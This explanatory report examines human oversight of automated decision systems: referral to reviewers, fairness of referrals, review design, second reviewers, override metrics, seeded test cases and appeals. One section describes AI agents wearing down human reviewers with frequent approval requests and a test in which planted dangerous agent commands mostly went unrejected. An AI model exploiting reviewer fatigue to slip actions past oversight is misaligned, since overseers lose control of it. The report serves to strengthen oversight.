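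The mix of referred cases can affect reviewers too. Pesenti and colleagues tested three referral methods on chest X-rays in which one condition was rare. When the methods referred 10% of all cases, they referred 38% to 48% of the rare ones. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some people got an even mix, while others got 90% of one kind.

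Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their queue. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62% when nine in ten were smooth. This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix, so after a long run of "smooth" they doubted themselves and switched to the other answer. Overall, participants got about 65% right with a lopsided queue and 75% with an even mix. The type of queue had no significant effect by itself, probably because participants did better on the rarer kind.

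The participants were amateurs sorting galaxies without feedback, so the result may not carry over to an officer who knows that most of her referrals are false alarms. Still, agencies could try the simple precaution of telling reviewers roughly what mix of cases to expect.

The most encouraging evidence comes from German breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI labelled a scan normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and left the rest unlabelled. According to the summary in *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than without it, and called back a smaller share of women for further tests.

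This was a rollout rather than a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement. Radiologists also still read the scans the AI was confident about, so the study supports using AI to advise only when it is confident, but doesn't show what would happen if the AI decided those cases alone.

### Groups that wait longer

A referral system can send cases from some groups to a person more often than cases from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that women and people from racialised communities may trigger referrals more often because the training data represent them poorly. Suppose a bank refers 40% of recent immigrants, who have short credit histories, and 10% of everyone else. If a review takes two days, recent immigrants are four times as likely to face that delay. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* notes that referral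 patterns in lending could also leak demographic information.

Referral rates don't have to differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions and decline to predict in about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender, but it rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the increase to harder mathematics and doesn't consider it unfair. A bank could make the same argument about immigrants, whose risk is harder to estimate from a short credit history, but they would still wait longer for a decision.

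Equal referral rates could make things worse for immigrants. If the bank narrowed the band for them, those with an 11% risk would be refused instantly instead of getting a chance to explain. Whether referral helps them depends on how well officers judge their cases, as *Unequal Uncertainty* says of judges. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) gives a way to test this by estimating how much referral changed accuracy for the referred members of each group. A lender could compare its officers' decisions with what the model would have decided, at least where it knows whether the borrower repaid. It could also reduce the delay by reviewing these files first.

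Designers can also build fairness into the referral rule. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) did this using data that included people's predictions about 1,000 real defendants. It reduced the difference between racial groups but did not always improve accuracy. In simulations by Madras and colleagues, the system offset a reviewer's bias by referring the two groups at different rates. If a bank's officers are prejudiced against immigrants, such a system might refer fewer immigrants to them. Immigrants may then get fairer decisions, but they would have less chance to speak to anyone, and the prejudiced officers would still decide the cases that are referred.

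## Designing the review and testing whether it works

Sending the right cases to a human reviewer achieves little if the review process pushes the reviewer towards the machine's answer. A loan officer's software might open each file with the score in red, put the applicant's letter three screens down, and accept a refusal with one click but require an explanation for an approval. The bank can change all of these features, and researchers have tested some of the alternatives.

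### Deciding before seeing the score

One option is to hide the recommendation until the officer has entered her own decision. She can still change her decision after seeing it, but she has to compare two views instead of just adopting the system's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and swapped the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

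| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people in the forcing designs did a little worse when it was right, at about 67% against 72%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

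When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that lets staff choose their preferred design may therefore get the one that leads them to miss the most errors. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Choosing ingredients is very different from professional work. In a later study, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgements, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026).

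In trading, a similar design could help the software as well as the person catch mistakes. The Citigroup trader who created a $444 billion basket noticed the error when a risk screen showed a different figure from the one expected. If the order form had required the trader to enter the expected value first, the software could have compared $58 million with $444 billion and blocked the order.

### Explanations that can be checked

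Explanations meant to help reviewers spot bad recommendations can also make those recommendations more persuasive. The EDPS notes that in the 2021 experiment on psychiatric treatments, clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

This isn't surprising, because the explanation for a wrong recommendation can sound sensible. "Two late payments and a short time in the job" reads like a good reason to refuse a loan, even if somebody else made the late payments.

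In five experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation should therefore give the officer something she can check quickly. If it reads "Unpaid phone bill, debtor born in 1971" and the applicant was born in 1988, she can see the mismatch in five seconds. To check "Debt history: minus 38 points", she would have to go back through the whole file.

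### Authority, time and effort

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that suit the role, most of which her employer controls.

A better review screen would have made little difference in two public programmes where staff had incentives not to intervene. Poland's employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the classification, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to review the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

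The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each review, not penalizing them for overriding the system, and providing training that includes examples of the system's failures. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop volume targets and keep the reviewer separate from anyone who gains from approving the output. At the car lender whose underwriters had to win business from dealers, that separation would mean giving decisions on risky loans to someone who doesn't work with dealers.

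Accepting and rejecting a recommendation should also take similar effort. The immigration officer who had one hour a day for written explanations could correct only four of the tool's 12 mistakes, because each recommendation she rejected took 15 minutes to explain. If the agency instead asked for a one-minute note on each of her 60 decisions, whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, the notes would take the same hour and she could correct all 12.

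Direct experiments on equal effort seem scarce, but an agency could easily run one by randomly giving half its officers the equal-effort version and comparing how many mistakes each half corrected.

### Feedback on outcomes

An officer who never learns how her decisions turned out can't tell whether her overrides help. Barot describes a 2019 experiment in which people estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with an algorithm's help. The participants did worse than the algorithm and couldn't accurately judge either its performance or their own.

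Reviewers in trading, credit and border control learn the results of their decisions at very different speeds. A trader can see within the hour what a blocked order would have cost. A loan may take a year to go bad, and by then the loan officer has handled thousands of others, though a missed payment in the first three months is an early sign. A border officer who admits an impostor will probably never find out.

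A loan officer also hears about her bad approvals but never about her mistaken refusals, which may gradually make her too strict.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two ways to arrange a second review. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both people decide without knowing what the other thinks, so neither decision influences the other.

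The organisation has to choose what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Each reviewer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly reverses 2% of the correct outputs, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently of each other.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 18 | 0 | 32 |
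| Two, and either can override | 42 | 38 | 46 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 32 | 1 | 19 |

Letting either reviewer override leaves more errors than having only one reviewer. The last rule works much better than the others, and the third person would see only about 61 of the 1,000 cases. But as with two officers confirming a face match, these results depend on the reviewers being independent, and real reviewers work from the same papers, the same training and often the same recommendation.

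### Agents that outpace their reviewers

AI agents can wear reviewers down by asking for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it may set in long before anything visibly goes wrong.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the programming agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the agent's commands while working on coding tasks. In each session, one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

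Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the automated check would have stopped, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

The information a reviewer is shown matters, as does how often she is asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A loan officer would be in a similar position if an agent asked her to approve "run income module 4" without telling her it would replace the applicant's payslips with an estimate.

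Companies are looking for ways to have people review fewer AI actions. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, and found that more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action than when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the rate of tiring rather than measuring it.

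Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then presenting all its changes together. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be worse. Either way, an officer could probably do more good by approving an agent's plan for checking an applicant's income and then reading the finished file than by approving each of the 80 steps between them.

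### Why the override rate proves nothing

Organisations often report how frequently their reviewers override the software's recommendations. An audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the lenders that follow a score 95% of the time, we can't tell from this figure whether the police were checking the recommendations.

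Two reviewers who override the same number of decisions can still differ completely. Suppose each reviews the same 1,000 cases, in which the machine made 50 errors, and each overrides 50 decisions.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Machine errors caught | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct outputs reversed | 0 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Errors left | 0 | 100 |

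Suppose a bank's credit model gets 5% of its decisions wrong, and two reviewers each override 5% of them. The first reverses only the wrong decisions and removes every error, while the second reverses only correct ones and doubles the number of errors. A bank that saw only the override rate would rate the two reviewers equally. It needs to know the share of the model's errors each reviewer catches and the share of its correct decisions each one wrongly reverses.

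Changes in the override rate are a little more informative than the rate itself. If an officer overrides 8% of recommendations in the morning and 2% in the afternoon, and the files are similar, she is probably getting tired. A fall over several months could mean the model has improved.

Time per case is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were too short to be real. An officer can't read a year of bank statements in 20 seconds, but a file that stays open for 20 minutes may have been left open while the officer did something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the bank sets a minimum of five minutes, many reviews will last five minutes regardless of how long the case needs.

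### Sensitivity and bias

*Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to tell the machine's errors from its correct outputs (*sensitivity*) from her general readiness to override (*bias*). If *H* is the share of errors she overrides and *F* is the share of correct outputs she overrides:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal *H* and *F*, and so a sensitivity of zero. A higher bias means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

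| | Reluctant reviewer | Ready reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 30 of 50 (60%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Correct outputs reversed | 19 of 950 (2%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Sensitivity | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Errors left | 39 | 103 |

These two reviewers are equally good at recognising errors, but the one who overrides readily leaves twice as many errors as the machine would have made alone. She needs to wait for stronger evidence before overriding more than she needs training in spotting errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the lowest total that a reviewer with their ability to recognise errors can achieve is about 35. That reviewer catches only 22 of the machine's errors and reverses about seven correct outputs.

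The ready reviewer misses 12 fewer errors but reverses 76 more correct outputs, so the bank should prefer her if missing an error does more than about six times as much harm as reversing a correct output.

### Planting mistakes

The organisation can calculate any of this only if it knows which outputs were wrong. To find out, it can mix *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known answers, into the ordinary work. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them.

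A bank could test its loan officers on old files whose outcomes it knows, after changing the recommendation in some of them. It would also need files with correct recommendations, because a test that counted only the errors caught would reward officers who override everything. The planted errors should vary in difficulty, since an officer who catches every wrong date of birth may still miss that the model failed to count savings.

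A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If an officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 200 errors spread over ten officers, the bank could estimate the team's average to within about six or seven percentage points.

Planting test cases can also change the behaviour it measures. If a border officer meets a real impostor about once in ten shifts and the agency sends one tester with a borrowed passport every shift, she will meet about 11 times as many impostors as before. The extra impostors may well keep her alert, which is a good reason to send them, but her results won't show how she performed when impostors were rare.

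### Comparing three sets of decisions

The organisation should compare the final decisions with those of the machine alone and of the person alone. Suppose a bank's machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 files, officers working without it make 120, and officers who see its recommendations make 70. The bank can truthfully claim that the machine helped its officers avoid 50 errors, but it would have had 20 fewer errors using the machine alone. In the meal experiment, too, people with the AI did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone.

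If officers record a decision before they see the recommendation, the bank gets all three figures from the same files. It can also count how often officers changed a correct decision after seeing the recommendation. But officers who know they can revise their first decision may not take it seriously, so the bank should also have them decide some files without any recommendation.

### The outcomes nobody sees

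A lender has trouble making these comparisons with real applicants because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose an officer approves 100 applicants the machine had refused, and 94 of them repay. She also refuses 100 applicants the machine had approved. The bank can judge the first group of overrides, but it has no outcomes for the second, in which she may have turned away 95 people who would have repaid. It also has no outcomes for the applicants that both she and the machine refused.

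The bank could approve some of these applicants anyway, at an average loss of 80 euros for someone with a 12% risk of default. If it lent to 300 randomly chosen applicants whose default risk the model estimated at about 12%, it would expect to lose 24,000 euros and would learn their true default rate to within about four percentage points. Some borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay, so the bank should limit the test to people near the threshold.

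The bank can also learn from differences between officers if it assigns files at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 default, and a lenient one approves 800 of another 1,000, of whom 54 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, her extra 200 borrowers account for 24 defaults, or 12%. That is above the bank's 10% threshold, so the bank loses money on these borrowers and the strict officer was right to refuse people like them. This comparison costs nothing extra, but the bank learns nothing about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

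Visa offices have the same problem, since someone who never gets a visa can't overstay it. Trading firms mostly avoid it because they can still see the market price after a risk officer blocks an order. They can work out fairly well what the order would have earned, unless it was large enough to move the price itself.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the applicant supply information that both the machine and the first reviewer missed. Someone who had no part in the first decision should hear it, since most people dislike finding their own mistakes. The new reviewer should read the applicant's account before seeing the score or the earlier refusal, and needs the power to reverse that refusal. The EDPS adds that the organisation should use complaints to find patterns of error and correct the system.

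A high success rate on appeal is as ambiguous as a high override rate. The hypothetical lender refuses 6,000 people a day, and 120 of them ask for a review. If reviewers reverse 48 of these refusals, or 40%, that doesn't mean 40% of all refusals were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review.

To find out what appeals miss, the lender could have the same reviewers read 120 randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed. If they reversed six, or 5%, about 294 of the other 5,880 refusals that day were probably wrong too. The appeals would have corrected only about 14% of the mistakes. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six reversals, but it is more useful than the 40%.

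### What each measure costs

The table uses the hypothetical lender and the border hall. The lender refers 3,000 files a day to officers, and each 12-minute review costs 10 euros. The border hall's gates send six travellers an hour to an officer.

| Measure | Trading | Borders | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | A few seconds to enter an order's expected value | Almost nothing if the officer compares the faces before seeing the score | €2,500 a day if it adds a minute per file |
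| Second reviewer | Only for large parent orders | 30 minutes of a remote officer's time per hour | €30,000 a day for all referred files |
| Seeded cases | Staff time for drills on a copy of the trading system | Testers with borrowed passports, or fictional visa files | €600 a day for 60 files |
| Missing outcomes | Cheap, since prices are public | Mostly unobtainable | €24,000 for one test of 300 loans |
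| Appeals | Little use after a trade is complete | Staff time, and often too late for the trip | €1,200 a day for 120 reviews |

In trading, the main drawback of a second reviewer is delay. If she takes two minutes to approve a £10 million purchase and the price rises by 0.05% in the meantime, the firm pays £5,000 more. The price is about as likely to fall, so the average cost is small unless the trader is acting on news that others also have.

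A second reviewer may be worth the cost to the lender. With a third person to settle disagreements, the extra reviews cost about 10,600 euros per 1,000 files and remove 20 errors, or 530 euros per error. A wrongly refused borrower costs the bank 400 euros in lost profit and a default costs 3,600, so the extra reviews pay for themselves if at least one in 25 of the errors they remove is a bad loan. The saving could disappear if the officers tend to miss the same errors, which the bank can check beforehand by giving two of them the same 60 seeded files.
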